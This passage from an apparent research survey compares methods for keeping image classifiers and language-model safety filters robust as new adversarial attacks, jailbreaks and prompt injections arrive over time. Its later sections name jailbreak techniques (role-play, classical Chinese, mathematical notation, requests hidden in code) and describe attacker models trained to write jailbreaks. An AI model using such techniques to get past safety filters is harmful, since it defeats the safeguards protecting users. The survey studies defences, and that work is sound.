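| Sampled replay | 8.68 | 7.01 | 15.69 | 29.44% |
| Worst-attack replay | 8.68 | 18.07 | 26.75 | 36.02% |
| Sampled replay, with ALR | 17.17 | 9.69 | 26.86 | 34.92% |

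On these figures, worst-attack replay without a penalty takes as much computation as sampled replay with ALR, and its union accuracy is 1.1 points higher. That lead is small. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiments, union accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points over five random seeds, and Dai and colleagues report a single figure for each method.

The training times may also not be equal. An appendix lists the same two starting networks, with identical accuracies, at 8.35 and 11.15 hours. With those figures, worst-attack replay would take 26.42 hours in total and sampled replay with ALR would take 20.84.

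For a defender with a deadline, the length of each update matters more than the total training time, because initial training takes place before the grace period begins. The last update took 3.35 hours with sampled replay and ALR, and 8.45 hours with worst-attack replay. Updates with worst-attack replay would keep getting longer with every further attack.

More training narrows the accuracy gap. With 25 passes per update instead of ten, the two methods finished at 36.83% and 36.87%, and the last update took 7.78 hours with ALR and 21.44 with worst-attack replay. Dai and colleagues also tried applying the penalty to the features just before the last layer instead of the logits. With ten passes and sampled replay, this variant reached 37.15%, slightly above worst-attack replay, and took about 20 hours in total, according to the appendix. Its clean accuracy was almost 4 points lower than with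 the penalty on logits.

They did not combine ALR with worst-attack replay. If most of ALR's benefit comes from the starting model, the combination might beat both.

### Other datasets and another order

The table gives final union accuracies for three datasets and both attack orders, with ten passes per update. Sequences that start with ℓ2 follow the order used above, and the others use ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor and then ℓ2. The last column gives results for joint training from scratch on the worst attack for each image.

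| Data and first attack | Newest only | Sampled replay | Sampled replay, ALR | Worst-attack replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.49% | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 15.78% | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 22.55% | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.29% | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 1.42% | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
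| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 9.92% | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

Worst-attack replay beat sampled replay with ALR in five of the six cases. On CIFAR-100, ALR lowered the final union by 2.5 points when ℓ2 came first and made almost no difference when ℓ∞ came first. Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting several attacks at once is very hard on that dataset, where even clean accuracy is 60% to 70%.

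Accuracy on an earlier attack also recovered on CIFAR-100. When the model trained only on the newest attack, its ℓ2 accuracy fell from 41.65% to 18.29% after training on StAdv, then rose to 42.95% after training on ℓ∞ noise, while its StAdv accuracy dropped from 30.83% to 7.55%.

ImageNette networks forgot much less. When ℓ2 came first, fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered ℓ2 accuracy by only 6 points, and fine-tuning on ℓ∞ noise then raised StAdv accuracy from 68.31% to 73.10%. The final union accuracy was low, at 22.55%, mainly because the network never learned to resist ℓ∞ noise well. Its accuracy on that attack was 27.21% right after ten passes of training on it, compared with more than 50% for a jointly trained network. ALR helped here by improving what the network learned, raising accuracy on ℓ∞ noise at the same stage to 46.68%.

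On all three datasets, every method that trained on the attacks in sequence ended with higher union accuracy when it started with ℓ∞ noise than when it started with ℓ2. On ImageNette, the network trained on ℓ∞ alone had 50.32% union accuracy over all four attacks, and fine-tuning on each new attack in turn left it at 50.29%. The choice of first attack can therefore matter more than the choice of remedy, although a defender can only choose among attacks that are already known.

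Joint training was better than every sequential method on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ as the first attack, worst-attack replay beat it by 4 points. Dai and colleagues also point out that sampled replay with ALR had a higher *average* accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any network they trained from scratch, 58.85% against at most 54.50%. Its union accuracy was 2.5 points below the best of those networks.

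The case for training in sequence depends on attacks arriving over time. Joint training on the worst of the four attacks took about 61 hours, and a defender would have to repeat a similar run after each new attack was discovered. A faster form of joint training, which picks an attack at random for each batch, took 13.15 hours on CIFAR-10 and reached 30.76%. That is slightly better than sampled replay without ALR, and it took less total time, so a defender who knows all four attacks from the start gains nothing by learning them one by one with that replay method.

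## DDeR, 2025: a separate router for each attack

Replay and penalties protect old knowledge in weights that all the attacks share. A defender can instead give each attack its own weights and keep them unchanged when training on later attacks. In CAD's experiments, separate defence networks performed much better than CAD by the end, although they had far more training data. The difficulty is choosing which weights to use at test time, when the system isn't told which attack produced the image.

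Two earlier defences made this choice among attacks known in advance. In *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) modified the layers that rescale a network's internal features by their mean and variance. These statistics differ between unaltered images and ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, so they kept a separate set for each and trained a small gate to blend the four results. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a full classifier for each type of perturbation and another network to identify the type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their system beat earlier jointly trained defences by more than 5% against the union of the three norms. Both systems train the part that makes the choice on all the attacks at once, which is impossible when attacks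 arrive one by one.

Dual-level Defense Routing (DDeR), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed for attacks that arrive in sequence.

### A weighted sum of experts

DDeR freezes the weights of CLIP, a large model trained to match images with their captions. It then adds experts, which are small modules that adjust the features CLIP computes. Each expert uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents a change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, which leaves few weights to train.

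Every attack gets its own router, a single layer that scores the experts for each image. DDeR keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$f(x) = \sum_i W_i\, M_i(x), \qquad W = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{topk}(R^t(h))\big)$$

M_i(x) is the output of expert i, R^t is the router for attack t, and h is the list of image features the router receives.

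Suppose there are four experts, k is 2, and the FGSM router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. DDeR drops the last two, and the softmax turns 2 and 1 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the two selected experts output 0.4 and −0.2 for some feature, the result is 0.73 × 0.4 + 0.27 × (−0.2), or about 0.24. A router for another attack might score the same two experts 1 and 2, which reverses the weights and gives about −0.04. The same experts can therefore produce different results under different routers.

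### Shared experts can still forget

Training on a new attack changes the experts, which all the routers share, but not the old routers. The FGSM router may still give expert 1 a weight of 0.73, but if PGD training has changed that expert, the weighted sum changes too.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a related problem on CIFAR-10. They made a network's routers robust and then trained its experts adversarially. The network as a whole became more robust, but the routers became easier to mislead, even though their weights had not changed.

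DDeR limits the damage by averaging. It stores a copy of the most active experts from earlier training and combines their weights with the current ones:

$$\psi^* = \rho\,\psi_{old} + (1-\rho)\,\psi_{new}, \qquad \rho = 0.5$$

If a weight is 0.8 after FGSM training and PGD training moves it to 0.2, DDeR averages the two values to 0.5. This halves the change, but neither router gets the value it trained with. Averaging also slows the drift without stopping it. If training on each of two later attacks moved the weight back to 0.2, averaging would take it from 0.5 to 0.35 and then to 0.275.

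*Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters* (Yu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2024) had already described a very similar system for learning new kinds of image, with a frozen CLIP model, shared LoRA experts, a router for each task and an automatic selector. After each task, the system freezes the experts that task used most, so later tasks can use them but not change them. After learning 11 image datasets in turn, it averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for ordinary sequential fine-tuning and 89.2% for a separate model fine-tuned on each dataset. Freezing stops the drift in those experts, but the number of experts is fixed, so a long sequence could leave none to train. The DDeR paper does not compare averaging with freezing.

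### Training the selector on summaries of old attacks

A second network, the adversarial sentinel network, selects the router using CLIP's ability to compare images with text. For each attack, it learns 16 vectors that stand in for the words of a description, and CLIP's text encoder turns them into a list of features. The sentinel network compares each attack's list with the features of the image and picks the router whose description matches most closely.

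The selector needs examples of several attacks to learn the differences between them, but each stage provides examples of only one. During the PGD stage, a selector trained only on PGD examples could get every answer right by always choosing the PGD router.

DDeR therefore replays artificial features. For each past attack it stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the image features, then draws new features from a Gaussian distribution:

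$$f = \mu + Lz, \qquad LL^{T} = \Sigma$$

Here z is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A covariance also records which features rise and fall together, unlike the averages that CAD stores.

For example, suppose two features each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The rows of L are then (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If z is (1, 0.5), the artificial features lie (1, 1.1) away from the mean, so both rise by similar amounts. With the variances alone, they would lie (1, 0.5) away. The developers' formula for Σ averages each feature's squared distance from its mean, which gives only variances, so DDeR may store less than their description suggests.

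The single Gaussian for each attack must also cover images from every class in the dataset. A dog and a truck probably differ far more in CLIP's features than FGSM and PGD versions of the same dog, so the distributions for similar attacks are likely to overlap. This overlap may not matter much, since routers for similar attacks may combine the experts in similar ways, and the selector could then find a suitable router without identifying the exact attack.

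### Scores on ImageNet-1K

The main test used five attacks on ImageNet-1K, in this order: FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool. The table compares DDeR and its partial versions with SSEAT, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues that replays stored adversarial examples. All scores are from the end of the sequence.

| Method | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
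| SSEAT | 56.84% | 57.36% | 58.75% | 59.41% | 59.07% | 61.01% |
| Sequence without remedies | 48.22% | 49.73% | 46.46% | 50.38% | 58.13% | 49.33% |
| Experts with shared routing | 54.17% | 55.93% | 55.26% | 56.39% | 62.32% | 54.46% |
| Separate routers and selector | 63.91% | 64.63% | 65.68% | 65.47% | 67.73% | 66.46% |
| Complete DDeR | 68.56% | 67.38% | 68.53% | 68.49% | 69.79% | 70.34% |

DDeR scored 9 to 12 points higher than SSEAT in every column. Sequential training without remedies showed signs of forgetting, because accuracy on DeepFool, the last attack, was 8 to 12 points higher than on the earlier attacks. With the complete method, this gap was at most 2.4 points.

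Average accuracy over the five attacks rose from 50.6% without remedies to 68.6% with DDeR, a gain of 18 points. Experts with shared routing contributed 6.2 points, separate routers and the selector added 8.7, and replaying artificial features to train the selector added 3.1. The separate routers, the selector and its replay training account for about two thirds of the gain, but the experiment introduced the routers and selector together, so it cannot separate their effects. Giving the system the identity of the attack at test time would show how much the selector's mistakes still reduce accuracy.

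DDeR reports only 58,000 learnable parameters, compared with 83 million for SSEAT, but this figure may cover only part of the system. The selector's vectors alone account for about 49,000, since there are 16 vectors of 512 numbers for each of the five attacks and another 16 for unaltered images. That would leave fewer than 9,000 parameters for all the experts and routers.

### Were the attacks aimed at the final model?

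Several of these scores would be very unusual if the developers had attacked each finished model directly. Five of the seven models had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack should give lower accuracy at the same budget. The difference was 2.05 points for SSEAT, 1.11 for DDeR and at most 0.25 for the other three. In a separate sequence of seven attacks, all seven models did better under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, although both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

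Some models in the ablation were also more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which should not happen under a direct attack. The model without remedies, for example, had an accuracy of 58.13% under DeepFool and 49.33% on unaltered images.

The DeepFool result is another clue. DeepFool has no fixed budget and keeps changing an image until the target model's answer changes, so a direct attack should succeed on nearly every image. Yet the complete DDeR model was only 0.55 points less accurate under DeepFool than on unaltered images.

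All these results make sense if Wang and colleagues made the test images in advance by attacking some other model. Gradient masking could explain some of the results, but it would have to affect seven differently trained models in much the same way. Wang and colleagues state only that training and test data were "generated according to the corresponding attack methods", and do not name the model they attacked.

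The developers almost certainly stored the training examples instead of rerunning the attack on each pass through the data. The CW attack took 1,000 steps per image, and ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images, so rerunning it would take more than a billion gradient calculations per pass. They trained the routers and experts for 30 passes on a single graphics card.

In another experiment, which looks more like a direct attack, the models trained on four versions of PGD, starting with 50 steps at 16/255 and ending with 20 steps at 8/255. DDeR's accuracy ranged from 24.12% on the strongest version to 55.78% on the weakest. Larger perturbation budgets and extra steps both lowered it, as expected.

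DDeR's advantage was much smaller in this experiment. It led SSEAT by 2 to 6 points and standard adversarial training by 1 to 4, compared with a 30-point lead over standard adversarial training under PGD in the five-attack sequence. The model has less to forget when it trains on four versions of one attack, which may explain part of the difference. But DDeR scored 55.78% on 20-step PGD at 8/255 after training only on PGD, and 67.38% on the same attack after training on five attacks including PGD. The images in the five-attack test were probably easier, so the smaller leads are a better guide to how DDeR would do against a direct attack.

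### Union accuracy and the three norms

The developers also trained models on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks in turn. DDeR's accuracy on these attacks was 58.33%, 42.75% and 38.21%, respectively. For all seven models, the listed union accuracy equals the ℓ1 accuracy to two decimal places.

Union accuracy, as Tramèr and Boneh define it, could equal the lowest single-attack score in one case, but seven exact matches suggest that the developers took the lowest of the three scores. If so, DDeR's true union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 38.21%.

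The budgets are also puzzling. They are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, which are common choices for CIFAR-10. But the ImageNet images are 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each value by only about 0.3/255. The ℓ∞ budget allows a change with an ℓ2 length of about 12, 24 times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 attack should therefore be much weaker than the ℓ∞ attack, but all seven models scored 12 to 16 points lower on it. The experiments may have used other budgets or measured them on a different scale.

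### Attacking the selector

The DDeR paper describes no attack that targets the selector. An attacker who knew the whole system could look for noise that makes the selector choose the wrong router, just as they could look for noise that misleads CAD's weighting network. This would do the most damage if the routers combine the experts in very different ways.

An attacker may not need to mislead the selector. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports separate attacks on the routers and experts of another system. The experts were much easier to fool.

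Maini and colleagues give a reason for optimism by showing, in a simplified setting, that an attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the network that identifies the perturbation and fooling the classifier it selects. For instance, noise that looks like an ℓ1 attack goes to the classifier trained to resist ℓ1 attacks. The argument is weaker for DDeR because its routers share experts, and those experts may no longer suit the attack a router was trained on.

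The abrupt switch from one router to another gives a gradient attack no gradient to follow, so a fair test would have to account for it. For each router, an evaluator could search for noise that makes the selector choose that router and the model misclassify the image. The defence would fail on an image if the search succeeded for any router.

### SHIELD: separate weights from one hypernetwork

SHIELD, which Krukowski and colleagues introduced in June 2025, generates separate weights for each task instead of storing them. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each task has an embedding, a short list of learned numbers, which the hypernetwork turns into a complete classifier. For CIFAR-100 split into ten groups of classes, SHIELD needs one hypernetwork and ten embeddings of 512 numbers each.

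The hypernetwork is shared, so training on a new task can change the classifiers it generates for old ones. SHIELD penalizes those changes:

$$L_{out} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \lVert H(e_s;\Phi^*) - H(e_s;\Phi)\rVert^2$$

H(e_s; Φ) is the weights generated from the embedding of task s, and Φ* is the hypernetwork before training on the current task t. The penalty needs the old embeddings but no old images. When Krukowski and colleagues made the penalty too weak, SHIELD forgot much of its fifth and sixth tasks.

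These tasks introduce new data, such as digits with scrambled pixels, digits at new angles, or new classes of photograph, rather than new attacks. SHIELD takes the range of values that an ℓ∞ attacker could choose for each pixel and calculates the range of possible outputs, layer by layer, instead of training on adversarial examples. For example, inputs of 0.6 ± 0.1 and 0.2 ± 0.1 with weights of 2 and −1 give 1.0 ± 0.3. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

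Krukowski and colleagues also say that this guarantee should survive later training if an image's logits change by no more than half the guaranteed margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. This condition is not enough, because it measures the change only on the unaltered image. Suppose an image has one feature, x = 1, which an attacker can move by 0.5, and the classifier is correct when its score is positive. If later training changes the score from x to 5x − 4, the score at x = 1 stays at 1 and the condition holds. But at x = 0.5 the score falls from 0.5 to −1.5, so the attack now succeeds. Krukowski and colleagues found that 96% to 99% of images met the condition on three datasets, but this doesn't prove that those images kept their guarantee.

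In the main experiments, SHIELD was given the task that each test image came from. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on the ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes was 61% to 63%, depending on the version. When SHIELD had to infer the task by running all ten classifiers and choosing the most confident, accuracy fell to 15.17%. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from at least 64% to 23.11%, so the choice was difficult even without an attack. Mistakes matter less when choosing between attacks, because every attack involves the same classes and the wrong router can still lead to the right answer.

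Krukowski and colleagues tested only one sequence of attacks, comparing SHIELD with AIR on unaltered images, FGSM and PGD. SHIELD does not train on adversarial examples, so it may not necessarily learn anything different in the FGSM and PGD stages. Its lead over AIR under PGD may therefore come from training on ranges of pixel values, which makes it weak evidence that separate weights prevent a network from forgetting earlier attacks.

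## Language models: retraining against new jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway, for instance by presenting it as part of a story. As new jailbreaks appear, developers retrain either the model or a separate filter that checks prompts before the model answers them.

Few studies have tested whether this retraining weakens resistance to earlier jailbreaks. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test, in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, and found almost no loss in a filter that they retrained from scratch on all the data they had kept. *COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) reports the clearest case of forgetting, though for a related attack, prompt injection.

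A model can also lose some of its safety training when someone fine-tunes it on ordinary, harmless data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that continual learning methods help prevent this loss. It differs from the forgetting caused by retraining against new jailbreaks, because the fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to resist a new attack.

### No perturbation budget, and a judge instead of a label

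An attack on an image classifier must stay within a perturbation budget. A jailbreak can reword a request completely, as long as it still asks for the same harmful help, so researchers limit the number of attempts instead. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 60 queries per request and counted the attack as successful if any worked.

Researchers can check a classifier's answer against the correct label, but they usually rely on another language model to judge whether a chat model's answer is harmful. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. In their tests of filters, an attack counted only if the filter let the prompt through and GPT-4o confirmed that the prompt kept its harmful intent. Success rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different judges or numbers of attempts.

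An image classifier loses clean accuracy when it is made more robust, while a chat model or filter starts to refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. A filter that blocks everything would get a perfect retention score, so that score needs to be reported with an over-refusal score. Qi and colleagues trained their filter on both harmful and harmless prompts, and it let through 80.0% of the harmless requests in one over-refusal test. When they left the harmless prompts out of training, it caught more harmful prompts but let through only 25.0% of the harmless ones.

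### An attacker and a defender trained in turn

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained two language models against each other, an attacker that learns to write jailbreaks and a defender that learns to refuse them. The first defender, M0, was a model other researchers had already made resistant to jailbreaks.

1. GPT-4o extracts strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks, and the attacker applies them to a set of harmful requests. The researchers store successful and failed prompts separately.
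2. The attacker analyses its failures and writes new prompts, and the researchers fine-tune it on the successful ones. This stage ends when the attacker succeeds on 95% of the requests or has had five rounds.
3. Another model writes a refusal for each successful prompt. The defender trains on these refusals, along with 20,000 ordinary conversations that help to keep it useful.

Wang and colleagues ran steps 2 and 3 twice, producing attackers A1 and A2 and defenders M1 and M2. To reduce forgetting, they trained each new defender from M0 instead of from the previous defender, using the stored prompts that had succeeded so far. This is closer to joint training than to sequential training. The prompts are stored examples, as in SSEAT, and the attacker does not rewrite them for the new defender.

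| Defender | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | A0 (original attacker) | 55% |
| M0 | A1 | 73% |
| M1 | A1 | 4% |
| M1 | A2 | 9% |
| M2 | A2 | 7% |

Each figure is the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of eight newly written prompts worked. The drop from 9% to 7% is only two requests and could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues report no results for A0 or A1 against M2, so the table doesn't show whether the final defender still resists the earlier attackers.

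Of six published jailbreaks tested on all three defenders, one, which hides the request in computer code, succeeded 68.5% of the time against M0 and never against M1 or M2. The other five succeeded at most 4% of the time against M0, at most 0.5% against M1 and never against M2. These results show no forgetting, but most of the six jailbreaks use a ready-made disguise and do not search for weaknesses in the latest defender. An adaptive attack that was not part of the training still succeeded 38% of the time against M2, down from 100% against M0.

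The 7% in the table also depends on the strength of A2. Qi and colleagues' attacker combines up to three of its 200 strategies in a prompt. It later succeeded on more than 92% of requests against the defenders that Wang and colleagues had released.

M2 and M0 had about the same average score on 11 tests of general ability, but none of those tests measures over-refusal. Wang and colleagues included XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, in the training data, so it could not serve as an independent check of over-refusal.

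### A filter tested again after each of six updates

Ming and colleagues studied a filter that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to protect chat models. Between April and June 2026 they updated it against six threats that had got past it. Three were jailbreak techniques that rewrote requests in classical Chinese, as role-play or in mathematical notation. The other three were kinds of harmful content that the filter had not learned to block.

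For each threat, language models wrote about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. Ming and colleagues kept every example that the current filter misclassified or classified with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones. They then trained a new filter from the original base model on the examples kept for all the threats so far.

The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks with the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, so missing attacks and blocking harmless prompts both lower the score.

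| Threat, in order of training | Just before its update | Just after its update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False territorial claims | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical notation | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

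Average forgetting over the first five threats is only 0.25 points, and the largest loss is 0.57 points, on role-play. Over-refusal also fell, from 66.87% of harmless role-play prompts with the original filter to 1.71% with the filter trained on role-play.

Part of this stability comes from the rule for releasing updates. A new filter can be released only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The role-play update failed this test at first because it scored only 93.46 on role-play. Its scores on the four earlier threats were 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than the previous filter's. A round of reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data brought those four scores back to about their previous level. The filter was trained from the base model, not from the previous filter, so training on role-play could not have overwritten what the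 previous filter had learned. The small drop may come from competition between the threats or chance variation between training runs.

All the retests used stored prompts, most of them from real traffic. Ming and colleagues also built a test set from a published attack that searches for effective prompts in classical Chinese. The F1 score on that set was 93.96 after the first update and 94.03 after the last. A real attacker could rerun the search against the latest filter, which would be a harder test. Ming and colleagues did not try training each new version from the previous one, so their results don't show how much forgetting the fresh start prevents.

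### Forgetting when training continues from the previous version

Sood and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on nine kinds of prompt injection in turn, each time continuing from the previous version of the model. In prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input, for example through a document it reads, so that the model follows them instead of its original instructions. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

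The method replays old attacks from a buffer of 60 stored examples. Each example has a prompt x, a safe answer y_s and an unsafe answer y_u. Before each stage, the method calculates how strongly the model prefers the safe answer:

$$m = \log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \log \pi(y_u \mid x)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer. The chance of replaying an example with margin m is proportional to exp(−m/η), where η controls how strongly the method favours difficult examples. If η is 1 and two examples have margins of 2 and 0, the method picks the one with margin 0 about 88% of the time. Sampled replay in continual robust training similarly favours the attacks that cause the most errors.

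Sood and colleagues compared two training objectives, direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DPO trains the model to prefer the stored safe answer to the stored unsafe one. In GRPO, the model writes several new answers to each prompt, a judge marks them safe or unsafe, and training makes the safe ones more likely. The table also includes a version of GRPO that replays all stored examples equally often.

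| Training | Backward transfer | Average incremental accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, difficult examples more often | +2.8 points | 85.0% |
| GRPO, all examples equally often | +0.3 points | 60.0% |
| DPO | −23.1 points | 62.6% |

With DPO, the model lost an average of 23 points on the first eight kinds of injection, even though training replayed old examples. Sood and colleagues suggest that GRPO works better because it trains on the model's current answers, including new answers to stored old prompts, and so corrects new weaknesses as they appear.

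Backward transfer can hide temporary losses. With equal replay, backward transfer was slightly positive, but average accuracy over the whole sequence was only 60.0%, which Sood and colleagues attribute to a drop in the middle of training. Results also vary by model. Even the best method had a backward transfer of −5.2 points on one of the two other models they tried.

Their retests used stored prompts that the model had not trained on, and did not measure over-refusal. The model answered general-knowledge and science questions about as well as before, so it was not refusing everything, but it could still refuse harmless requests that look suspicious.

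Qi and colleagues also continue training their filter from its previous weights, but their attacker keeps its old strategies and applies them to the current filter. This is a form of replay that uses regenerated examples instead of stored ones. In tests that paired filters and attacks from different stages, later filters resisted earlier attackers better than earlier filters did. The success rate of attack types left out of training also fell, from 54% to 26%.

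### A perfect score that doesn't measure forgetting

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated one small filter on ten jailbreaks in turn, without replaying the earlier ones. They reported that it blocked 100% of the test prompts for every jailbreak and concluded that it remembered the earlier ones. But they tested each jailbreak just after the filter had learned it, so the scores don't measure forgetting. CAD's developers tested their nine ℓ∞ attacks in the same way.

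Over-refusal may explain part of the perfect score. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues updated all the filter's weights instead of only an adapter. The filter then blocked every test prompt for each jailbreak, but its F1 score was only about 80.0 on 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were harmful and 314 harmless. If F1 treats harmful prompts as the class to detect, a filter that blocks everything would score 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314), or 80.3, so the fully retrained filter may have blocked almost everything. The adapter version scored 85.2, only 4.9 points higher than a filter that blocks everything.

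### Rapid response, self-play and written rules

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained a filter against six jailbreak strategies from one example of each, using a language model to write 1,000 similar prompts per strategy. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions, with only a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. The filter learned all six strategies together, so the experiment did not test whether training on new strategies makes it forget earlier ones.

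A filter that isn't retrained can also miss more jailbreaks over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on one month of prompts and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Under a stricter limit on false alarms, weekly retraining on accumulated prompts, which the filter labelled itself, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. The test prompts from each period mixed old and new jailbreaks, so the results don't separately measure how well the filter still detected old ones.

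In self-play, the attacker and defender improve by training against each other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that this improved safety by 17.33% more than training the defender against a fixed attacker. *CHASE* (2026) tested its defender after each of three rounds on the same five attacks, none of which it had trained on. The average harmfulness score, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115. This shows that the defender's robustness carried over to attacks outside its training, but not whether it stayed robust to attacks from earlier rounds.

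*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) stores safety rules from past jailbreak attempts in an external memory instead of retraining the model. The weights stay unchanged, so new training cannot overwrite old knowledge. But as the rules accumulate, they could conflict with one another or make the model refuse more harmless requests.

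## What the cases share and where their tests differ

All the studies train a system on attacks in sequence and measure how much resistance to earlier attacks remains, but they use different attacks, keep different material from earlier training and assume different attackers. Most of the language-model studies retested old attacks with stored prompts. Some image studies also reused stored attacks, while others did not.

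The table lists the main CIFAR-10 sequence for each case, except for DDeR, which used ImageNet-1K. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAD. SSEAT and DDeR come from a different group, whose first author is also named Wang.

| Study | Attacks in order | Stages | Old material kept | Test examples | What the attacker knows | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
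| Cai and colleagues, curriculum | Unaltered, then PGD with 1 to 7 steps | 8 | None, but mixing reruns old attacks | Apparently regenerated | Whole network, except in black-box tests | Union accuracy |
| Zhou and Hua, AIR | FGSM and PGD in both orders, with or without unaltered images | 2 or 3 | Previous network | Probably regenerated | Probably the whole network | Final accuracy per attack |
| Wang and colleagues, SSEAT | Unaltered, FGSM, PGD, SIM, DIM, VNIM | 6 | 1,000 images and the previous network | Stored | Not the defended network (black-box) | Final accuracy per attack |
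| Wang and colleagues, CAD | PGD, SNIM, VNIM, CW, DeepFool, EAD, EADEN, OnePixel, SparseFool | 9 | Class averages of features | Aimed at the original classifier | Original classifier, not the defence (gray-box) | Average over attacks so far |
| Dai and colleagues, continual robust training | ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, ReColor | 4 | None, but replay reruns old attacks | Regenerated | Whole network (white-box) | Union accuracy |
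| Wang and colleagues, DDeR | FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack, DeepFool | 5 | Feature statistics and old expert weights | Probably stored | Not stated | Final accuracy per attack |

The entries for AIR are partly inferences. The CAD paper describes AIR's setting as white-box, and AIR's scores under PGD are close to those of other networks that researchers attacked directly. AIR's formal definition also lets the defender know which attack is used at test time, although its single shared classifier does not need this information.

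### Which scores can be compared

Four of these studies report CIFAR-10 accuracy under ℓ∞ noise of 8/255. Under PGD, CAD scored 94.5%, SSEAT 78.35% and AIR 43.00%. Sampled replay with ALR scored 36.39% under AutoAttack. We can't conclude from these scores that CAD is twice as robust as AIR, because the tests gave the attacker different levels of access to the defended system, and scores were lower where access was greater. The CAD score also comes from the first stage, before there was anything to forget.

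The tests also differ in timing. Wang and colleagues measured SSEAT after the whole sequence of attacks, while CAD's main comparison tests each attack just after the model has adapted to it. Wang and colleagues argued that measuring at the end is more practical.

Within one study, scores are usually comparable if the methods were tested on the same images against the same attacker. CAD's main comparison does not use the same attacker for every method. Wang and colleagues list black-box results for the adversarially trained baselines because, they argue, a gray-box attack cannot apply when the defence and the target are the same network.

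Remedies from different studies can be compared more fairly by how much of the gap between unprotected sequential training and joint training they close. In the ℓ2-first sequence on CIFAR-10, sampled replay closes 77% of the gap in union accuracy, and adding ALR raises this to 93%. After training on PGD and then FGSM, AIR closes slightly more than the whole gap on PGD. AIR's task was easier, though, because its figure covers one old attack, while the replay figures cover the union of four. SSEAT, CAD and DDeR cannot be compared this way because their main comparisons do not include joint training on the full sequence.

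### Stored examples give only an upper limit

An attacker who can attack the updated system can also try any stored example, so accuracy under the best available attack cannot exceed accuracy on the stored examples. It can be far lower if later training has introduced weaknesses that rerunning the old attack can exploit.

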